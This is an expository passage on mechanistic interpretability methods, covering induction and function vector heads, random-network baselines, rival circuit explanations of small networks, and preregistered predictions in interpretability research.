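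They give three reasons why earlier work had reached a different conclusion. The most important is that the result depends on how learning from context is measured. In most of the larger models, removing induction heads has more effect on the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, while removing function vector heads has more effect on accuracy in tasks learned from examples. Earlier studies had also not allowed for heads that score highly as both kinds, and some had relied on small models. In the smallest model tested here, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

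Induction heads could still have been necessary during training. In the model checkpoints Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads, and suggested removing induction heads during training to test this.

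Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with every token that could be predicted by copying from earlier in the text (31.7% of tokens) left out of the loss. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token an induction head should attend to. Only one head in the altered model ever did. Most strong induction heads therefore seem to exist because copying lowers the loss. This is a more direct answer about why training produced a part than biologists can usually get about why a part evolved.

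Leaving out tokens also gives a model less to learn from, so Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that skipped the same number of tokens at random. This control serves the same purpose as the widowbirds whose tails Andersson cut and glued back at normal length. After 5,000 steps, the models were tested on continuing random sequences that repeated. The normal model was right 93.7% of the time and the random control 93.5%, while the model without copying practice was right 13.3%.

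That model still learned tasks from examples. Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that can't be solved by copying, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples containing the right answer, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% to the normal model's 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training, though only the normal one had the sudden rise in induction heads. The altered model also developed function vector heads.

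The original inference from timing was therefore misleading for tasks like these. The experiment also weakens the stepping-stone conjecture but doesn't rule it out, because some heads in the altered model still attended to the right place, though less strongly. Accuracy was low in both models. The main comparison rests on one run of each, although two more seeds and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

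Induction heads still do the copying they were first seen to do. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that these heads are vital for copying nonsense word for word, and that without them models paraphrase text they would otherwise copy exactly. Other heads, which copy whole words or phrases by meaning, handle tasks such as translating a word.

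## Random networks and rival explanations

Şahin and colleagues could tell what a model gains from practising copying by comparing it with other models. Many papers that explain a trained network offer no such comparison. Researchers can add one by running the same method on a network that has learned nothing and checking whether the method still produces a good-looking explanation. They can also look for other explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

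### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A scanner records signals from many small volumes of tissue, called voxels. The standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The error came from running many tests without correcting for their number. If each of 10,000 voxels has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will produce one.

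Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has the same kind of problem. They gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its vectors for each sentence. Several of the directions along which these averages varied most were correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

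The comparison with the salmon is inexact, because an untrained network's activations contain information about its input, while a dead fish has no information about the photographs. Each word has its own random vector, so a probe can probably learn that the vector for "awful" tends to come with bad reviews. That correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

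### The randomisation test

Méloux and colleagues propose a test for this mistake. A researcher scores an explanation of the trained network, for example by a probe's accuracy, then applies the same method to B null models, which here are copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 99 random networks matches or beats the trained network's score, p = 1/100. If four do, p = 5/100. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, each of the 100 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would do so by chance one time in 100. The added 1 counts the trained network itself and keeps p from being zero.

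They tested this by comparing BERT with 20 random copies. In the sentiment test, which used 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against the usual baseline of always guessing the most common label.

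BERT's training may still have taught it something about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If just one random network scores as high as the trained model by chance, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a bigger test might well find a difference.

The positive result also needs caution because, as the salmon study showed, running many tests makes a false positive more likely. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for testing all of them divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which gives 1/240. A p-value that low would require at least 239 random networks. The finding about the middle layers is still believable, because earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do best there, but 20 networks can't establish it alone.

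The choice of null model determines what the test measures. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations on their names. This time they kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors already contained some geographic information, so the test measured whether the layers above had learned to add more, and the trained model's final layers had.

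### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. They then test how well a model can use each description to predict where the feature is active, much as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons, and call the result the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained model's. Scores fell to near chance only in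 a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

This control suggests that the high scores come from information already in the input. In an ordinary random network, a word starts with the same vector each time, and the random layers pass much of that information on. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z records which few concepts are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the vector is still a mixture of the same few concepts, so an autoencoder may still separate them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that random layers make activations sparser.

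The features did differ in a way that the scores missed. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

measures how widely the feature's activation is spread. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be low and did not rise with depth, which means that many of their features were detectors for one word or a few. High entropy isn't proof of an abstract concept, however, since features from the control with ever-changing word vectors had high entropy too.

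Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and the gap between trained and random Pythia models was also wider at the smallest sizes. Another study found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Each new study therefore has to run its own comparison with a random network, because results from one model or kind of data may not hold for another.

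A newer baseline keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They report that these baselines match ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. For example, the editing test replaces the features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

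The word "match" fits only some of the results. The closest scores came from a version whose directions could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This constraint is looser than it seems. A direction at the limit is 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is a unit vector learned in training, which can point anywhere at right angles to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in absolute value, so a learned component of 0.6 is large.

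When the directions could not move at all, two of the scores dropped. In one design, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. Another design scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on causal editing, instead of 0.72 to 0.74. Both measures therefore do detect learning. But on a third measure, how well the best single feature predicted a concept such as sentiment, Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen random directions and fully trained ones both scored 0.70. Their explanation is that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

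### What a random network cannot rule out

If an explanation scores better on a trained network than on random ones, training made a difference to the score. This doesn't show that the explanation is right, because a rival explanation of the same network might pass the same test. It also doesn't show that the network depends on what the researcher found, as the experiments on class-selective neurons made clear. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar".

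A harder test is to try a method on something people already understand. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were common and most were rare, as seems to be true of concepts in text. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Nobody could have told from the variance alone that most of the directions were wrong or missing.

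In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with about 3,500 transistors. They ran three video games on it and treated each game as a behaviour. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling some transistors stopped one game and left the other two running.

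The chip's transistors perform small logical operations that all kinds of programs use, and none is specific to one game. Someone who didn't know this could have announced the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but this correlation is little help in working out what those transistors do. The two concluded that the methods found plenty of structure without revealing how the chip processes information.

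This shows that a finding can be causal, repeatable and nothing like what a random circuit would produce, and still suggest the wrong explanation. It doesn't prove that the same methods fail on brains or trained networks, which differ from an engineered chip in many ways.

### When many explanations fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine its value. Suppose that y = abx and that we can observe only x and y. If y is always six times x, then ab = 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. More observations of x and y won't determine which pair is right, because every pair with the same product predicts the same data.

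Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A and not B, or B and not A". The network was small enough for them to test every candidate circuit.

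They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Next they worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. To pass, a match had to survive interventions. Changing a step in the logical formula and changing the corresponding activations in the network had to have the same effect on the output every time. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. So even a strict causal test could not determine which formula the network used. (Sutter and colleagues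 have since proved that methods of this kind can find explanations even in random networks.)

The total of more than 45,000 explanations is less serious than it sounds. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same formula in different neurons, and many of their circuits presumably differ by only a neuron or a connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. When they trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four functions.

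Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing only the simplest explanations still left more than one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run an exhaustive search like this on a large language model, so we don't know how many explanations would fit one.

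Redundancy is one reason there are so many rival explanations. If a network has two pathways that can each produce the right answer, a circuit containing either one will pass a test of whether it works alone. Two researchers could then find different pathways and each truthfully report a complete circuit, without either having described what the network does.

### Scoring an explanation by its errors

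In the salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network and measuring how well it answers a stated set of causal questions. One such question might be what the network would output if a certain attention head were missing. The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(q, e),

where the sum runs over the questions q, μ(q) is the weight given to each question, and D(q, e) measures how far the explanation's answer is from what the network actually does. Researchers have to state which questions count, what form an explanation may take and how to measure error. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest expected error.

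Suppose that under one explanation only head A can recall a name, and under another heads A and B can each recall it alone. Both correctly predict that the model gets the name right on ordinary text, so both have an error of 0 on that question, and it can't distinguish them. They differ on how often the model is right without head A. The first predicts never, the second predicts always, and the true figure is 90%, so their errors are 0.9 and 0.1. If this question has a weight of 0.2 and the question about ordinary text has a weight of 0.8, the expected errors are 0.18 and 0.02.

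The example also shows how much the error depends on the weights. A researcher who gave nearly all the weight to ordinary text could report a tiny error for either explanation. The formula can't stop researchers from choosing questions they already know a favourite explanation answers well, but it makes the choice visible to readers. Méloux and colleagues describe the framework as tentative. They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, as medical trials do for the effects of a drug, so that readers can see when many candidate explanations remain.

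### Two explanations of the same network

Rival explanations also arise without anyone searching for them. In 2023, two teams explained the same kind of small network in different ways. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue for a system for auditing papers.

The network receives two shuffles of five objects, a and b, and must output their product ab, which is the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and with this way of combining them they form the group S₅. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

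Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Group theory provides ways to assign each shuffle g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the shuffle that changes nothing, and its matrix has the largest possible trace. The Fourier method that another network had learned for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(θ), where θ is the angle by which the answer is wrong.

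Several kinds of evidence supported the theory. Two patterns it predicted accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the main product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing parts that the theory treated as noise did no harm. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication itself. In the main set of hidden neurons, the product matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while the separate matrices for a and b accounted for 76.7%.

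Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They noticed that a neuron's input from a shuffle took only a few distinct values and was the same for every shuffle in a coset. An example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

A neuron of this kind can check whether the combined shuffle moves an object from place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves the object from place 1 to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place m to place 5. The object ends up in place 5 only if k and m are the same. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron subtracts the value of m from the value of k. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If k is place 2 and m is place 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the neuron's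 activity rules out the move from 1 to 5. Some mismatches give a negative result, which the neuron can't output, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those. Knowing which of the 25 possible moves did not happen is enough to identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of the input from one shuffle reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. They also changed the neurons to output the absolute value of the sum. On their account this should help, because each neuron could then signal every mismatch, and the loss did fall. They saw no reason to expect that on the matrix account.

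They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices was equally compatible with cosets. For example, the output scores could resemble traces because the number of cosets two shuffles share correlates with the trace. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. It is easiest to picture with four objects as the corners of a tetrahedron. Every shuffle of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the solid, so it has a matrix. A neuron's input from a shuffle g has the form

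f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b,

where b is now one corner and a is a fixed direction. In words, the shuffle moves the corner, and the neuron receives the corner's new position along that direction. This number comes from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. But it depends only on where one corner ends up, so it is the same for a whole coset of shuffles, as Stander and colleagues had said. With five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that an input has both of the properties that the earlier teams observed exactly when it has this form.

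The teams had therefore described the individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how they combine. In the new account, there is at least one neuron for each pair of corners, and all of them use the same direction a. The sum of their outputs is highest for the right answer. This also explains why the networks in the 2023 results had learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first set has five corners and needs only 5² = 25 neurons, while the second has at least ten and so needs at least 100. This explanation is post hoc, since the frequencies had already been published, but the same rule also puts the other sets of matrices in the right order.

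### What decided the matter

Wu and colleagues used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without running it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, rather than relying on how well the explanation fitted what people had already seen. They started with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right on that input. A vague explanation leaves so much unspecified that the possible reduction exceeds the lead, so the proof cannot guarantee that the real network is right.

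They tried this on 100 newly trained networks:

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and close to 0% for the rest, which gave the average of 50.4%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for instance by using different directions for different pairs of corners. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. But the researchers identified the departures after seeing which proofs had failed, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how much they had explained. All 100 networks had the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so the earlier checks would have missed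 the gaps that this method exposed.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues had to make choices to turn the explanation into a proof, and they accept that these may have been too pessimistic about whatever the coset explanation left open. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation alone either, since it leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

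In their most instructive check, they repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network in which the coset explanation could not be true. The results went in the same direction. The original interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was only weak support, because a network that works differently can pass them too. Revealing this required a trained network with a different mechanism, since a random network would not have solved the task.

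### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, a view Méloux and colleagues set out in their study of XOR networks. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, it is adequate, even if a second explanation works equally well. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

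This is a good reply when the explanations make the same predictions about everything anyone wants to know. People who only want to predict how a shuffle network will answer can use either of the 2023 accounts, or assume that the network will answer correctly. But explanations that make the same predictions on ordinary inputs often make different ones about what will happen after the network is changed, and changing networks is one of the main reasons for explaining them. If two pathways can each produce a harmful answer, a developer who has found only one may remove it and expect the behaviour to stop. The harmful answer will still appear, even though the explanation predicted the model's outputs well before the change.

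## Writing predictions down before looking inside

A developer who expects a harmful answer to stop is making a prediction that can fail. Researchers can look for such failures by writing down what an explanation implies before they run the experiment. A registered prediction is fixed in a dated record, with its pass mark, before the team sees the relevant data. Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, after large projects failed to reproduce many published findings. The practice is newer in mechanistic interpretability.

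### Why a prediction can count for more than a fit

How strongly a result E supports a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio,

P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

which is the chance of the result if H is true divided by its chance if H is false. Multiplying the odds on H before the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain attention head copies names, which is odds of 1 to 4. The team predicts that removing the head will at least halve the model's accuracy on names. If the chance of such a fall is 90% when the head copies names and 10% when it doesn't, seeing the fall multiplies the odds by 9. The new odds are 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%.

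Now suppose the team runs the experiment first and explains it afterwards. Whether accuracy falls or holds up, the team will say that the head copies names, adding in the second case that other heads compensate for it. The result would probably fit the team's story even if the story were false, so the fit is weak evidence. If the chance of a fit is 95% when the story is true and 90% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the probability that the story is true rises from 20% to 21%.

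The explanation about other heads may still be right, since networks often have backup components. But it needs its own test, such as removing those heads too.

### Whether the timing itself matters

Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for fitting a theory to data one already has, and they have long disputed whether prediction is better. Choi reviews the dispute in *Preregistration and Predictivism* and connects it with registration.

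Many philosophers judge whether a theory predicted a fact by asking whether the theorist used that fact to build the theory, rather than whether the fact was discovered after the theory was proposed. Mercury's orbit is a well-known example. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that the orbit drifts in a way they couldn't explain when Einstein's general relativity accounted for it, and scientists still took this as strong support for the theory. Einstein did not use the drift to build general relativity, so it counts as a prediction by this test.

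This version has a difficulty too, which Alan Musgrave raised in 1974. Two scientists might arrive at the same theory, one using two sets of data and the other using only the first. The second set would then support the theory when the scientist who hadn't used it proposes the theory, but not when the other does, which is odd because the theory is the same.

Patrick Maher's answer is that successful predictions are evidence about the method behind a theory. Imagine someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets a jumble of heads and tails. Peter called every toss in advance, while Adel watched and wrote them down. Both now say the next toss will be heads. We should believe Peter, who evidently has some way of knowing, and give Adel's guess a 50% chance. Marc Lange objected that if the tosses had alternated between heads and tails, we would trust Adel just as much. On Lange's view, a theory fitted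 to the facts afterwards is weak when those facts have no obvious connection.

Feature labels vary in the same way. "French text" is a simple pattern, so if it fits every passage on a long list, it has some credibility even though someone wrote it after reading the list. "French text, recipes and some surnames" is more like the jumbled tosses, and it needs to fit a new list before anyone relies on it.

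John Worrall asks whether the data were needed to build the theory. Philip Gosse, who believed that the Earth was only thousands of years old, proposed that God had created it with fossils already in the rock. His theory fits the fossils perfectly, but only because he built them into it, so the fit gives nobody else a reason to share his belief. Such a theory can still gain support by predicting something new. The astronomer John Couch Adams explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This did little to support Newton's theory of gravity until Johann Galle saw the planet, Neptune, through a telescope. A team that explains away a failed ablation by suggesting spare heads should likewise look for those heads.

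Parker's model of dung flies does fairly well by Worrall's standard, because he didn't need the known mating time to build it.

The date of a prediction seems to matter only because readers usually can't tell whether a team used the data, and a date can show that the team could not have. Worrall thought that in a mature science one can tell this from the theory alone. Interpretability is clearly a younger field, and Choi replies that in such fields a theoretical reason is available for almost any choice, so it's hard to know whether the reason or the data came first.

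Finnur Dellsén argues the opposite, that accommodation has an advantage. People who fit a hypothesis to whatever the data show have little reason to distort the data, whereas people who have announced a prediction want it to come true. Choi answers that registration fixes the analysis in advance, which leaves less room for distortion. This is a good answer as long as researchers follow their plans.

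### Severe tests and honest scores

Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim had there been one. Writing a prediction down doesn't make its test severe. For example, the prediction that removing an attention head will change the model's output would be true of almost any head. A more specific prediction, which could easily be false, is that removing the head will halve the model's accuracy on names, while removing any of ten similar heads will reduce that accuracy by less than a tenth.

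The number of tests also matters. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing a test, and a team runs 20 independent tests of false claims. The chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 64%. A stricter threshold reduces this risk, as in the tests on BERT's 12 layers, but readers can only ask for one if they know how many tests the team ran, which they can learn from a complete record.

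Researchers can also attach a probability to each prediction and score it afterwards. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Someone who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who is also right 70% of the time but always says 95% averages 0.27, which is worse than saying 50% every time. The score therefore penalises the overconfidence that hindsight encourages.

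### The steps in order

A team that suspects an attention head of closing quotations could proceed as follows:

1. Explore freely on one part of the data. The team can read any examples, try any tool and change its mind as often as it likes.
2. Fix the hypothesis in a sentence that could be wrong, for example that the head finds the opening quotation mark and so tells the model to write a closing one.
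3. Fix the measure, such as how often the model closes quotations correctly without the head, and the rules for leaving cases out.
4. Fix the pass mark, say a fall of at least 30 percentage points.
5. Choose controls and a rival. Removing other heads of the same size is one control. A rival might be that the head only counts words since the last punctuation mark, in which case short quotations should hardly suffer.
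6. Date the record, preferably somewhere the team can't change it.
7. Open the held-out data once and run the planned analysis.
8. Report every miss, and label any idea that came later as exploratory.

Researchers can pre-register in stages when some choices are hard to make at the start. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica describes a two-stage form that she and four colleagues designed for machine learning. Researchers first record the problem, data, measures and the methods they will compare against. They record the details of their own method after training, but before opening the test data.

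When six PhD students tried the form, several needed reminding to be specific about their measures. Three said that if their test scores had been disappointing, they would have taken steps that could have spoiled the result unless fully reported, such as adjusting the model and trying the same test data again. The researchers had just explained the purpose of registration to them.

### Predictions without a full registration

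Interpretability researchers have sometimes made risky predictions less formally. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't show the board, but the researchers could recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations using small neural networks as probes. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, did badly. This seemed to be evidence against a popular hypothesis that networks represent features as directions.

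Neel Nanda expected the linear representation hypothesis to hold for Othello-GPT too. The published evidence suggested otherwise, so his prediction could easily have failed. In 2023 he found that linear probes work well if they classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. But the prediction was only that some linear code existed, and a researcher who can try several codes has several chances to find one. The evidence is stronger because Nanda could also change the network's moves by editing activations along the directions he found, which probably wouldn't have worked if he had just been lucky in his choice of labels.

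A team led by Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. In early 2023, Turner wrote in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that each team member had recorded predictions throughout the project, partly to limit hindsight bias. He published the questions before the results, invited readers to answer them, and promised to share the results whatever they were.

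One question was whether the team could easily send the network to chosen places by editing at most 10% of its activations. One reader gave this a 25% chance and another 90%. The team reported in March 2023 that it could partly redirect the network, sometimes by changing a single activation. The readers' Brier scores are 0.56 and 0.01 if this counts as success, and 0.06 and 0.81 if it doesn't.

It is hard to tell which scores are right because the question didn't define "easily", and the first reader's version, unlike the second's, required success in at least 75% of mazes. Other questions asked what the team would "conclude". When one reader asked what that meant, another replied "conclude what you want". The forecasts usefully recorded what people expected, but without clear criteria for scoring them, no one could determine who had been right.

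In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features, the model ended the line differently. They said afterwards that they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

Readers learned what the team had expected only when they learned the result, so they can't tell how confident the team had been or what it would have accepted as evidence against planning. It is still reassuring that the team found the opposite of what it expected, because it had no stake in that answer. The interventions are good evidence for planning even without a dated prediction, but one would have added evidence about how well the researchers could foresee such results.

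### A hypothesis that failed twice

In 2026 a researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of data, including Othello games, Bach's music and aircraft tracks. The researcher hypothesized that a network's residual stream contains a piece of information if and only if the network needs it to predict the next token. For two of the seven, the researcher put predictions in a public git repository, which keeps a history of every change to its files, before training the networks.

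The first test used mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the destination, but not the starting square. A probe for the starting square should therefore have scored at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. It scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a difference of 0.15, so the prediction failed.

The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to say that attention might also carry forward some information from fixed places in the input, whether or not the network needs it. A second test used web server logs to check both parts of the new version. The revised hypothesis predicted that the network would keep the size of the first request in a session, which attention could copy, but would not keep a running count of large responses, which the network would have to compute and did not need.

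The gap for the first request was 0.17, as predicted. But the gap for the running count was 0.29, and it was still 0.22 after correcting for position in the session, which rises with the count. The researcher dropped the general claim about what networks need and kept only the claim about copying.

Without the dated files, people could easily have mistaken the claim about copying for the original idea. The claim still has little support. The researcher counts two successful advance predictions for it, but one seems to be the maze result that the idea came from. The claim may also add little to what people already knew, that attention copies things.

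### Testing on new networks

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on networks they have not examined. They then change the proposed mechanism, with controls, to see whether the behaviour changes. Finally, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

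Bugaud tried this with a claim about simple recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. The claim was about dimensions of a network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input is. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the cases the registered test picked out were correct, and the test found 92.0% of the cases it should have found. Altering the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

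The most informative figure may be that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, so the thresholds were evidently not a formality. But passing one is not enough by itself. If each threshold let through 5% of false hypotheses, 15 false ones would produce two or more passes about 17% of the time, which is a good reason to have the later stages.

### Twenty-three passes out of 29

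A language model doing mathematics sometimes gets a plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for the layers responsible in five open models, using matrix determinants and integration by parts as tasks. They used a first batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers and the pass marks, and kept 2,253 other cases for the tests. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they froze a plan for each model in git, with six predictions in each plan.

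In their main intervention, they took the direction d in activation space that separates minus from plus, scaled to length 1, and replaced an activation h with

h − α(h·d)d.

Setting α to 1 removes the part of the activation along d. Setting it to 3 reverses and doubles that part. They expected this to turn wrong minuses into pluses in most of the models.

For Microsoft's Phi-4 they predicted almost no effect, even though its sign errors were the best localised of all. 97% of the errors on determinants and 100% of those on integration peaked in the last quarter of the network. The forecast was correct. At the highest dose, the intervention changed 5 of 122 wrong minuses on determinants and 3 of 68 on integration. In Meta's Llama 3.3 it changed 13 of 14 on integration. So knowing where a model makes a decision doesn't mean one can change it there.

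Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed. One of the 23 was exploratory, because the steering test for Llama came after the freeze. Four of the six misses were for Google's Gemma 3. The plan for that model named layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 had the strongest effects. Agarwal and colleagues scored the plan as written.

The main results, however, report Gemma's stronger effects at layers 58 and 60. The main text says the researchers had fixed those layers using the first batch, but an appendix says they identified them using the held-out data. If the appendix is right, the held-out data are not an independent test of these effects.

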